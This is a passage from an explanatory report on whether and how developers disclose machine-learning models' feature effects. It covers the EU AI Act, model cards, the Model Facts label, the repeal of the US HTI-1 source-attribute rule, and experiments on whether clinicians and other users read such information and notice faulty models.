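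Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, notice anomalies and override its output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the system operates. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and stop using it.

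None of these articles mentions feature effects, so whether providers must disclose them depends on what users need to interpret an output or notice an anomaly. A provider might argue that a list of inputs and some accuracy figures are enough. A hospital could reply that its staff can't recognise abnormal behaviour without knowing how the prediction normally responds to age or type of admission. The hospital's argument is stronger for models with familiar inputs, but the wording of the articles doesn't settle the question.

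The Act comes closer to sensitivity in Annex IV, which requires providers' technical documentation to include what the system optimises for and the relevance of its different parameters. However, providers keep that documentation for regulators and don't have to give it to users. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, argue that the Act and similar frameworks lack a practical, standard way to get information to clinicians and patients.

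The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A model that only helps a ward plan its beds may not count as high-risk.

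### Model cards and performance by group

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They mainly asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, different conditions, and combinations of these. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections in the proposal, including one for factors that may affect performance, such as demographic group or the instrument that collected the data, and one for the results for each factor. However, the evaluations in published cards tend to give one figure for a whole test set, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024).

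A table of performance by group shows how far the predictions are from the outcomes in each group, such as emergency patients. Readers can mistake it for sensitivity information, because a table of feature effects might also have a row for "emergency". That row would show how much the prediction changes when a patient's admission type changes from elective to emergency. Either table can look fine when the other shows a problem.

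Sex is not a feature in the hospital model. Suppose half the patients are women, and women stay half a day longer than otherwise similar men. The model predicts 3.18 days on average for both, while the true averages are 3.43 days for women and 2.93 for men. A model card would show that predictions are 0.25 days too low for women and 0.25 too high for men. But the feature effect of sex is zero, so a user who looked only at effects might conclude that the model predicts equally well for women and men.

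In the asthma case, by contrast, a model card with separate results for patients with asthma would have shown accurate predictions, because those patients had died less often. The warning came from the feature effect for asthma.

### The Model Facts label

The asthma case also influenced a format for clinicians. A team at Duke University had built a model that predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During a discussion of how staff would use it, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recall in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that the danger was not immediately clear, but that on reflection they thought of the pneumonia model.

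The Model Facts label is a single page based on the information that comes with food, drugs and medical devices. It gives the model's name, location and version, a summary of the model, its method for calculating the risk score, its performance, directions for use and warnings. The example label, for a sepsis model, includes warnings to clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A hospital that adopts a model needs a new label with results for its own patients.

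These warnings cover changes of purpose and place, but Sendak and colleagues don't ask developers to show the effect of each input. The label would therefore not have exposed the asthma problem either. They describe the format as a starting point that needs rigorous testing. Developers can choose whether to provide the label, but a US health rule, since repealed, required software makers to disclose 31 items about their predictive tools.

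Moon and colleagues developed a newer label for mental health technology through a committee of the American Psychiatric Association, and it comes a little closer to covering feature effects. Its layer of detail for clinicians covers the model's input features, any interpretability methods the developers used, and the results and limitations of those methods. A developer could still provide only a ranked list of features. The label hasn't been formally tested with users.

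### What published model cards contain

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 counted what developers put in their cards. Most looked at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and they used different methods:

- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety terms.
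- Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 11 kinds of information in each of 100 cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.
- Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people check 39 elements in the cards of 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text.
- *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to extract fields for about 98,000 models.
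- *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword check of 18 popular cards.

None of them counted feature effects or any other sensitivity information as such. The table shows the nearest category in each.

| Audit | Nearest category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Safety-specific fields | Present for 75.2% of models |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Interpretability | Absent from over 80% of cards |
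| Kadasi and colleagues | Bias, risks and limitations | No information for 96% of models |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | Technical limitations | Present for 16.7% of models |
| *Learning From the Best* | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | Present in 12 of 18 cards |

The interpretability figure is the most relevant. It suggests that at most a fifth of the cards contained anything like a feature effect, and probably far fewer did, since a card can discuss interpretability without showing how any input changes the output. Mamirov and colleagues also propose a scoring system for documentation that gives points for items ranging from energy use to jailbreak tests, but none for interpretability.

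The results for risks and limitations vary widely because the researchers counted differently. A card with one safety term counted towards the 75.2%, whereas the annotators in the sentiment study looked for specific information under each heading of a template. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* also reports that 0% of models had explainability or intended use fields present. Other audits found cards that describe intended use, so the extraction software probably missed these fields.

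Kadasi and colleagues found a more basic problem in 23% of the sentiment models, which had ambiguous output labels such as "Label0". A user could measure how often rewording a review changes the output label, but wouldn't know which label meant the review was positive.

Many models have even less documentation. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. When developers adapted an existing model, the new card tended to be shorter and contain more template text. An organisation that uses an adapted model may therefore have to look up the original's card as well and work out what still applies.

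Some of the missing information may be in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited how developers of 26 code-writing models disclosed the ethics of their data, labour and other resources. The model cards contained no evidence for 55% of the items, but this share fell to 34% when the researchers also searched technical papers and other documents. A paper about a medical model might report feature effects, but few clinicians will look for them there during a shift.

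These audits all covered openly shared models, many of which process text or images and have no short list of named features. Vendors of hospital and bank models often share their documents only with customers, so the audits can't show how often those documents include feature effects.

### The case against fuller documents

Developers have reasons to keep documents short. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that documentation takes time and money and can delay a release. More thorough documents are harder to keep up to date, and they can overwhelm readers, help attackers or reveal proprietary information. Mamirov and colleagues add that developers rarely update their documents after major changes to a model.

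An outdated feature effect can do harm. If the vendor's document still showed the emergency effect from before retraining, the ward manager might reject a model that had already adapted to the new discharge route.

The problems of cost and staleness are easier to solve for feature effects, though, than for most documentation. Software can redraw the curves whenever the vendor changes the model and print the version number and date on each one. Somebody still has to check the curves and explain what each feature means, but doesn't have to write a new report every time. Documenting a language model takes more computation, since even the small experiment with admission notes took 2,500 runs.

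The risk of copying gives vendors a stronger reason to hide sensitivity curves. Anyone who knew the general form of the hospital model could recover its formula from four predictions: 2.0 and 3.0 days for elective patients aged 50 and 70, and 3.5 and 4.9 days for emergency patients of the same ages. Copying a complex model takes many more predictions, but a customer who can change an input and see the result can collect them. Hiding the curves therefore gives little protection unless the vendor also restricts such tests.

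Applicants could also abuse some of this information. Suppose a credit score jumps when a borrower's card balance falls below 30% of the limit. An applicant who knew this could borrow from a friend, pay down the card for a day and get a better score without becoming any more likely to repay. This is a good reason not to publish the curve, but it doesn't justify withholding it from the loan officers and validators who have to judge the model. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less detail than those for customers, partners or regulators. A vendor could therefore keep the curves out of its public model card and supply them to the bank under contract.

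Fuller documents are also harder to read. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest separate versions for different audiences, though this means more work for the developer. A one-page label like Duke's might have room for two or three curves, so someone who knows the ward would have to help choose which to show.

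## Do users read the information they are given?

Suppose the vendor of the length-of-stay model supplies its feature effects, and the hospital puts them behind a link next to each prediction. To benefit from them, the ward manager must still open the link, read the page and understand it. When someone reports that users "don't use" a model's documentation, the users may never have received it, or they may have failed to open, read or understand it. The table follows 100 imaginary users through these four steps.

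| Step | How to measure it | Users who get this far | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Check what the software shows each user | 80 | 80% |
| Opened | Access logs | 20 | 25% |
| Read | Eye-tracking, or time spent on the page | 10 | 50% |
| Understood | Questions with right and wrong answers | 6 | 60% |

Only 6 of the 100 users understand the information in practice, although an audit of availability would correctly give a figure of 80%, and a test in which everyone had to read the page might correctly give 60%. The steps also need different remedies. If the page were clear enough for every reader to understand, the 6 users would rise to 10. If a more prominent link doubled the number who opened the page, they would rise to 12, provided the shares at later steps stayed the same.

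### The US rule on source attributes

The largest attempt to make such information available was a US health rule known as HTI-1. ONC, the federal health IT office, certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Developers had to comply with the rule from 31 December 2024 (JD Supra, *Special Report*). Certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, then had to offer 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it.

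None of the 31 attributes was a feature effect. The closest was a statement of whether the tool used certain inputs, including race, sex and date of birth. Under this attribute, the vendor of the hospital model would have had to disclose that the model used age, but not how much each extra year adds to the predicted stay. The vendor wouldn't have had to mention admission type, which wasn't a listed input. The history of the rule is therefore evidence about whether people read documentation in general, and only indirectly about whether they read sensitivity information.

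On 29 December 2025, HHS, the health department that ONC belongs to, proposed removing the requirement (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025, or HTI-5). The department argued that there was no public evidence of a benefit to patient care. The law firm Reed Smith also lists agreement with the White House's policy of deregulating AI as a ground for the proposal.

ONC released its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October 2026. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it still removed the source attributes. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office. The requirement will have lasted almost exactly two years.

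#### The arguments about who reads

As Nonalgorithmic reports it, ONC's main claim about use, which concerns the second step, is that clinicians rarely opened the documents during care. Nonalgorithmic gives no figure but accepts the claim, and replies that clinicians treating patients were never the main readers. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters also said that the main readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams.

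The regulation gives this reply some support. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software had to let "a limited set of identified users" activate predictive tools. People who decide whether to activate a tool have more reason to study its training data than a nurse who receives its alerts. Counting how often clinicians opened the documents during care would miss most of the reading done by the people making that decision.

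ONC also said that it had seen no benefits that justified the cost and that the requirement affected a fairly small group of developers, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change. But a few developers can supply many users. Richwine and colleagues found that most hospitals with predictive AI have models from the company that supplies their health records. The savings are also hard to compare with the benefits, because HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, which covers much besides predictive tools.

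Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that, besides the documentation requirement, the repeal ends developers' duty to keep the attributes up to date, as well as federal checks on how they manage risks and monitor models for drift. Low readership is a poor reason to end those checks, because a developer who notices that a sepsis model has stopped working can fix it whether or not any clinician has opened its documentation.

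ONC had also planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that health providers feared having to verify that software had these features, and that small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to demand them in a contract. Source attributes raise much the same problem. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require all 31 in their purchase agreements, but a rural hospital may be unable to do this even if a large hospital system can.

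### No evidence of benefit after one year

HHS made its argument about missing evidence 363 days after developers had to start complying. Missing evidence counts against a benefit only if someone would probably have found evidence of a real one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that source attributes help patients. If they do help, the chance that someone could show it within the first year might be 5%. Finding no evidence should then lower the observer's estimate to 0.475/0.975 = 49%. If a large trial with an 80% chance of detecting a benefit had been running, finding no evidence would lower the estimate to 0.1/0.6 = 17%.

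A benefit from the documents would be hard to detect. If they led 5% of hospitals, which is a guess, to reject a faulty tool that would have kept each patient in hospital half a day longer, the benefit would be large for those patients but only 0.025 days when averaged over all hospitals. If individual stays vary with a standard deviation of 3 days, a study would need about 115,000 patients with the documents and as many without them for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Differences between hospitals would raise that number. The rule also gave all developers the same deadline, so there was no obvious group of hospitals to compare with.

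Supporters of the repeal can answer that a regulator shouldn't have to prove a costly requirement useless, and that those who want to keep it should show some sign of a benefit. This is a fair position on the burden of proof but a weaker argument about the facts, since it would apply equally to any safety measure in its first year.

However, a year was long enough to measure use. Software can record each time someone opens a document, and a few months of these records, broken down by job, would have shown whether safety teams were reading what clinicians ignored. HHS would have had a much stronger case if the records showed that hardly anyone in any role had opened the documents.

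### How many readers are enough?

Low readership matters less if a few careful readers protect everyone else. The informed minority hypothesis in economics holds that, in a competitive market, a few buyers who read the terms may be enough to stop sellers from offering bad ones.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tested the idea in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to read more than a small part. The researchers concluded that the effort of reading and understanding the terms put shoppers off, since the page was very easy to open.

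A hospital, unlike a shopper, can pay someone to read for everyone else. One member of an AI committee who reads the training data section carefully may prevent a bad purchase that would affect thousands of patients. But not every hospital with predictive AI gives that job to a committee. And a committee that reads the documents before a purchase will not notice when a new discharge route makes the emergency effect out of date, so the hospital still needs somebody who knows the ward to notice such changes.

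Sometimes information exists but outsiders can't get it. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human clinicians reviewed them, which means the reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Few outsiders had read these records because they couldn't get them, so the low readership didn't show whether the records were useful.

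### Clicks, dashboards and eye movements

Access logs are the easiest way to measure whether people open information about a model, but the result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose the hospital admits 100 patients a week, so the model makes 5,200 predictions a year. If the ward manager opens the feature effects only for the two reviews each year, the click rate is 100% of reviews but 0.04% of predictions (2/5,200). A vendor looking at the rate per prediction might remove the page for lack of interest, even though the manager used it exactly as intended.

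The same difficulty affects dashboards that track a model's performance. A dashboard may refresh all day without anyone looking at it, and someone who checks one only once a month may still find a serious fault. A more useful measure is how many of the people responsible for a model opened its dashboard in the week after an alarm.

Published measurements of whether people read AI documentation seem to be rare. Researchers more often ask people whether they read it, and the answers may be unreliable. Nutrition labels helped to inspire the Model Facts label for clinicians, and *Location, Location, Location* (Graham and Jeffery, 2011) compared what people said about reading nutrition labels with their eye movements. Participants looked at grocery products on a computer screen and said whether they would buy them. A third said that they almost always looked at the calorie content on labels, but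 only 9% of participants did so for almost all the products in the study. Doctors may read a sepsis model's label more carefully than shoppers read nutrition labels, but they are also likely to think that they ought to read it, which could lead them to overstate how often they do.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. The physicians made a prescribing decision, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with one of four types of explanation, and then decided again. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not give the accompanying explanations appreciably more attention. How useful they said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

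This study is relevant to the third step, though a person can look at a chart without taking it in. With 19 physicians, it could also have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that suspicious users do not automatically look at the explanation, even when it is already on the screen. Its last result is a reason to be cautious about interview studies, since users who praise an explanation may hardly look at it.

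### What downloads show

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and tracked the models' downloads using figures that Hugging Face publishes. Adding a card was moderately associated with a higher weekly download rate.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of models with and without cards, because the researchers added the cards themselves. But a person can download a model without reading its card, and there are several ways a new card could raise downloads:

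- The added text may help search engines find the model.
- A full page may make the model look well maintained, even to someone who only glances at it.
- Visitors may copy the example code and skip everything else.
- Some may read about the model's uses and limits and decide that it suits them.

Only the last of these involves reading that would help a user judge a model. A very good card could also reduce downloads if users read it carefully. For example, a hospital that learns from the card that a model was trained only on adults should not download it for a children's ward.

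*Learning From the Best* studies popular and unpopular models on a larger scale, using data collected in February 2026 on 66,909 Hugging Face models. It compares the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%, then does the same for likes. By both measures, the popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. A classifier using 31 features of this kind could tell popular from unpopular models fairly well, with an AUC of 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes.

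The direction of causation is unclear because the researchers recorded the cards and the models' popularity at the same time. Long cards may attract users, but developers of popular models also have more reason to write long cards, and large companies can afford both good models and good documentation. The number and size of a model's files were also among the important predictors, but that doesn't show that users read the files. The sample excludes models with fewer than two likes, which alone cut it from 967,002 models to 66,909, so the results don't apply to most models.

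Download counts also include automatic downloads. A program that fetches a model every night adds about 30 downloads a month without anybody seeing the card, while a hospital might download a model once and use it for 500 staff. The correlation between downloads and likes in this dataset was only 0.36, so the two measures reflect rather different things. A person has to visit the page to like a model, but a like doesn't show which part of the page, if any, they read.

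### Tests of understanding

Researchers who study the fourth step usually give people a document and watch or question them. This skips the earlier steps, so the results show what users could understand under good conditions rather than what they understand at work.

Crisan and colleagues took this approach in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). An ordinary model card is a fixed page, but an interactive one also lets readers explore the information and try the model on their own inputs, so it can supply sensitivity information as well as a description. The researchers interviewed 30 people, first experts in machine learning and AI ethics, then analysts who used models in their work without formal training in them. Participants thought aloud as they went through different versions of the cards. The researchers concluded that careful design and interactivity helped orient the analysts, and that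 plain language, visual cues and warnings made even the fixed content easier to follow.

Thinking aloud is a good way to find out where readers get stuck, but it doesn't give a score, so the study doesn't show how many more people understood the interactive card than the ordinary one. Participants also had an interviewer beside them and nothing else to do, whereas an analyst with a deadline might never use the interactive parts.

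Frey and colleagues found that people did not understand the Model Facts label's performance table, arguably the most important part for deciding whether a model is good enough.

Such tables are easy to misread. Suppose a label gives a sepsis model a true-positive rate of 80% and a positive predictive value of 20%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, the model correctly flags 40 and raises 160 false alarms, so only 40 of its 200 alerts are right. A nurse who thinks the true-positive rate means that 80% of alerts are right will trust them far too much. The sentence "of every 5 alerts, 1 is for a patient with sepsis" gives the same information as the 20% without using a technical term.

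Feature effects have the advantage that their units are often familiar, such as days of stay per year of age, and even the untrained participants in the study by Jin and colleagues could follow a simple curve. But a user can read the numbers off a curve correctly and still misunderstand what they mean. A test for the hospital model should therefore include questions about meaning as well as values:

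| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer is the predicted stay of an elective patient of 70 than of one aged 60? | 0.5 days | The user can't read the plot |
| Does emergency admission add the same number of days at every age? | No, it adds more for older patients | The user has missed the interaction |
| If a clerk relabels an emergency patient as elective, will the patient go home sooner? | No, only the prediction changes | The user takes the effect for a cause |
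| Emergency patients now go home a day sooner than they used to. Will the plot show it? | No, not until somebody retrains the model | The user takes the plot for a report on current patients |

The third and fourth questions are the important ones for judging whether the model still fits, and a user could read every number on the page correctly and still get both wrong. Asking users whether the plot was clear would not reveal these mistakes. A fair test would also give some users only the accuracy figures, since an experienced ward manager might answer the third question correctly without any plot.

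Tests like this are small enough to run before a document goes into use. A hospital could give each of two drafts to a different group of 20 nurses. If 16 of the 20 answered a question correctly with one draft and 8 with the other, the difference of 40 percentage points would be nearly three times its standard error of about 14 points. A difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The hospital would still have to check the access logs afterwards to see whether staff open the document, because some clinicians have predicted that disclaimers will go unread.

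## Do users who see sensitivity information notice a bad model and act?

A ward manager can understand a model's feature effects and still miss a fault, or notice the fault and keep using the model. To find out how often this happens, researchers give people a model with a known weakness and record what they do. In some experiments, people judge single predictions, such as an apartment's price. In others, they decide whether the model is fit to use, which is closer to what the ward manager does at a review.

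### Correcting single predictions

Seeing a model's feature effects can make people worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices, nearly all with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw essentially the same predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while the rest saw only the inputs and the predicted price. A coefficient is the simplest kind of feature effect, so the experiments directly tested sensitivity information.

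The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than it would have with one bathroom. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. A repeat with 750 new participants and more typical American prices gave the same result. Seeing the coefficients of a two-feature model helped people predict its output, but not correct it. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave the most accurate estimates.

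Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Participants had also just guessed what the model would predict, and those who saw the coefficients tended to guess high, which may have raised their own estimates. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they knew there was a model, and the coefficients no longer did any harm. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message moved further from the model's price, and also seeing the coefficients made no significant difference for them.

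The third experiment indirectly supports the advice to write down expected effects before looking at a plot. The support is indirect because participants wrote down prices rather than effects, and because the comparison is between separate experiments.

The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the unusual apartments on that basis. The coefficients helped the researchers look for a flaw in the model but hindered the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another. Poor results on single predictions therefore don't show that feature effects are useless for reviewing a model.

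#### Clinicians and heatmaps

Professional knowledge did not protect clinicians from a biased model in one experiment. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on.

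| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up 2.9 percentage points | Up 4.4 |
| Biased | Down 11.3 | Down 9.1 |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment gives no good evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model, though the interval is also consistent with heatmaps recovering more than half of the loss.

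*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes one of the biased models. It predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its explanation highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. To find the fault, a clinician had to infer from a coloured patch over the bones that the model was reacting to age. If age were a named input, a curve of the prediction against age would show a jump at 80, and finding the fault would take much less inference. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a display.

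*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which heatmaps also added little. The surgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase could easily be due to chance. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

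Some positive results can't show whether users notice a bad model and act. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would look as useful as one that helped them think.

### When checking is cheap

Overreliance means accepting a model's wrong predictions, and researchers usually measure it as a share:

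overreliance = wrong predictions that the user accepts / all wrong predictions the user sees

Overreliance is the share of a model's wrong predictions that a user accepts, so a user who accepts 3 of 6 wrong predictions has an overreliance of 50%. Explanations have often failed to reduce it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check a prediction by weighing the effort against the benefit. If so, an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

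Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance, presumably because solving the maze was already easy. It made no difference in medium mazes (25 by 25) either, although the researchers had expected it to. In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and made participants more accurate. Explanations that took more effort to check reduced overreliance less. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, so participants seem to have been making a choice rather than blindly following the AI.

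The same reasoning suggests that a ward manager should look at feature effects during periodic reviews rather than for every prediction. Suppose comparing one prediction with the curves takes 2 minutes, 1 prediction in 50 is badly wrong, and each bad prediction leads to 30 minutes of rearranging beds. Even a perfect check would save an average of only 30/50 = 0.6 minutes per prediction, less than the 2 minutes it takes. But if the manager studies the curves for an hour at each of two reviews a year, the time averages about 1.4 seconds for each of the year's 5,200 predictions. An outdated emergency effect distorts the predictions for about 2,080 emergency patients a year, so finding it once would make up for many hours of review.

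In the maze, anyone could see the path cross the wall because both were on the screen. But on the ward, the curve for emergency admission looks the same before and after a new discharge route opens, so only someone who already knows about the route can easily check the curve.

### Judging the model itself

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults that feature-effect curves could reveal. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used the curves of an additive model, and five used SHAP plots of a different model with nearly the same accuracy. Participants counted as noticing a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more tests.

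| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The ages of some high earners replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions about the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors shown to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

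The replaced ages produced a spike at 38 in the plot of income against age. Recognizing the spike as odd takes no special training, and the researchers had asked about the relation between age and income, yet most participants did not question it. One commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." With 11 participants, the true share who would notice could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%.

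The old data is the study's closest example of a model that no longer fits the world, and nearly everyone noticed the problem. But Kaur and colleagues had asked them directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. This suggests that asking users whether a relation still holds may help them notice a bad model as much as showing them the plot does.

They also surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw doctored plots, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features look most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Of all participants, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds were in favour. People read the additive model's curves more accurately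 than the SHAP plots, and were more sceptical of doctored curves than of doctored SHAP plots.

#### Looking for something in particular

A spurious signal is something that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. Participants saw the photographs, the predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3, depending on the heatmap. For a model that relied on a spurious signal, the background of the photographs, they were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it.

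Participants rated a model trained with wrong labels lower, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. But they mostly judged it by its predictions, so the low ratings are weak evidence about the heatmaps.

A larger experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a warning helps by telling only some of its 200 participants about possible spurious signals. Besides heatmaps, it tested a list of influential training examples and TCAV, which scores how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, such as a striped pattern. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely deploy".

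| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, so participants became unsure but didn't reject it. The median rating fell below neutral only when people had both a warning and TCAV scores. TCAV is the closest of these methods to a feature effect because it attaches a name to what the model relies on. A ward manager who writes "room number: no effect" on a sheet has likewise named a suspected signal in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for optimism about finding signals that nobody suspected, but it evaluates explanations with a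 calculated score rather than by testing what users notice.

#### Curves and a biased loan model

Feature-effect curves did badly in a recent experiment. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 818 people, mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning, in a series of online studies. In the main comparison, 438 of them each went through seven scenarios in which a model that favoured men recommended granting or refusing a loan. Six scenarios showed a single applicant. The other compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

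Each participant saw one of six kinds of explanation. One kind showed how the model's output for a single applicant would change as each feature changed, using lines (individual conditional expectation curves) for features such as age and bars for features such as sex. The table gives average scores.

| Explanation | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
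| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Curves and bars for one applicant | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors, a set of if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who saw the curves perceived the least bias and trusted the model most, although everyone had the same biased model. They scored low on understanding partly because of the questions. Two of the three were about which feature mattered most and which features pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". People can read those answers directly from an attribution but have to work them out from curves. None of the questions was about what the model would recommend if the applicant were a man, which people can see at a glance from the curves.

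The questions about bias are harder to explain away, since they asked whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors. Printing the size of each effect beside its curve may help a little. In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues compared the original curves with a version that made this information explicit. People detected the bias more accurately with the explicit version, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

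In the main comparison, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they saw more bias. Lower trust is the right response to a biased model. A hospital that chose the display that gave staff the most confidence would have picked the curves, but confidence was the wrong basis for the choice.

#### Too much irrelevant detail

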